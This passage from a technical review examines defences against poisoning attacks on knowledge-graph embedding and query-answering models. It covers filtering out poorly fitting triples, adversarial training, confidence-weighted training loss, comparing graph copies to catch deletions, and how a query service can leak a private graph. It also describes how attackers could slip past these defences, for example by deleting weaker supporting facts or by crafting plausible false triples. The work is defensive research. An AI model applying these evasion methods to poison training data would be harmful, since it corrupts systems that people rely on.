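Betz, Li, Zhao, Memariani and their colleagues tested no defences against their own attacks. The most useful tests come from related tasks. Xi and colleagues tried to protect a query-answering system by scoring how well each fact in its graph fitted its neighbours and removing the worst-fitting 10% or 30% before training. The table gives the share of correct answers in the top five for ordinary queries, which the attacker was not targeting.

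| Queries about | No filter | 10% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Diagnoses | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| General facts (Freebase) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

For queries about vulnerabilities, raising the share of removed facts from 10% to 30% lowered the attacker's success by 0.23 on the same measure, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary queries by 0.21. The attack ranks its own false facts by how well they fit, which may be why a mild filter was not enough. The filter in the Scorpius experiments had the same drawback.

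Xi and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds misleading queries with their correct answers to the training data. This helped against attacks that steered the system to a particular wrong answer, especially when the training queries contained more misleading details than the attacker's. It helped much less when the attacker would accept any wrong answer. It cannot stop an attacker who only edits the graph, because the queries are then normal.

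### Methods designed for accidental errors

Many more methods exist for finding accidental errors than deliberate ones. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the facts in NELL, a graph that software extracts from the web, are wrong, or some 600,000 of roughly 2.3 million triples. Checking every triple in the graph at half a minute each would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

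Automatic detectors either look for triples that break learned rules or estimate each triple's credibility with an embedding model. HEAR, one of the methods in the survey, checks whether the paths between two entities support the triple that links them. *ADKGD* (2025) recommends running such a check after building any knowledge graph. These detectors could catch crude additions, such as many of CRIAGE's, but are less likely to catch RATA's, which look plausible to a KGE model. A detector based on a KGE model should score each triple with a model that was not trained on it, because training on a false triple makes it look more plausible.

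*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) builds the same idea into training, by giving each triple a confidence $C$ that controls how much the model learns from it. A loss of this type can take the form

$$L = \sum_{x \in G} C(x)\,\max\big(0,\; \gamma - f(x) + f(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ is an altered version of the triple $x$ and $\gamma$ is the gap in score that training aims for. A triple with a confidence of 0.1 has only a tenth of the usual influence. Unlike a filter, this method does not have to discard doubtful facts completely, so a wrongly suspected fact still contributes something. A plausible false triple would get a high confidence, however, and keep nearly all its influence.

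*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) trains models to withstand noise in the vectors themselves. In its tests, even a little random noise in the entity vectors sharply lowered Hits@10. But a well-chosen edit pushes a vector in a harmful direction rather than a random one. In a model like DistMult with vectors of 200 numbers, a shift in the worst direction changes a score about 14 times (√200) as much as a typical random shift of the same length. A model that tolerates random noise could therefore fail after a much smaller deliberate shift.

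None of these methods can restore a deleted fact, because detectors examine only the triples still in the graph.

### Protecting the facts that matter

An owner can notice deletions by keeping old copies of the graph and comparing them before each retraining. If the graph changes often, this produces a long list of changes, most of them harmless. The owner has the same graph as the attacker, so they could use the attacks to find the changes that deserve attention. The rule-based attack takes minutes to find the supporting facts for thousands of predictions. A bank, for example, could run it on the predictions it cares about most and require a second person to approve any change to the facts it finds. This would work best where predictions depend on one or two facts, which is also where a single deletion does the most harm.

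For symmetric relations, the owner can add the missing direction of every link before an attack. Once the graph contains both (break, related_form, breakable) and its reverse, the model no longer has to predict either. If an attacker deletes one, the owner can restore it from the other, so a lasting attack has to delete both. Adding the missing links should introduce few false facts in WN18RR, because its symmetric relations almost always hold in both directions.

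For other relations, the owner would need independent evidence from further sources. One result from Xi and colleagues suggests that this would help. Their attack was less effective on queries with more separate conditions for the answer to meet, because the false facts affected only some of the conditions. The high-ranking additions in *Mind The Margins* often raised the MRR, but they are a model's predictions, not independent evidence, and any false ones would become training data. Memariani and colleagues did not test whether a graph with these additions is harder to attack.

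All the measures in this part still need testing against attackers who know about them. An attacker who knows that the bank guards the strongest supporting fact could delete the second strongest, or several weaker ones.

### Hiding the scores or the graph

Withholding or rescaling plausibility scores achieves little if the attacker has the graph and can train surrogate models on it.

Keeping the graph private is more promising, but a public query service can leak it. Xi and colleagues describe how an attacker could start with a few known entities, ask the service what each relation links them to, and repeat this with every new entity in the answers. They had not yet tested this. If it works, the attacker can rebuild part of the graph even from a service that never returns a score, and a partial copy may be enough for an attack like theirs. Limiting queries per user would slow the attacker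 down, but it would not protect an open graph such as Wikidata, which anyone can download in full.
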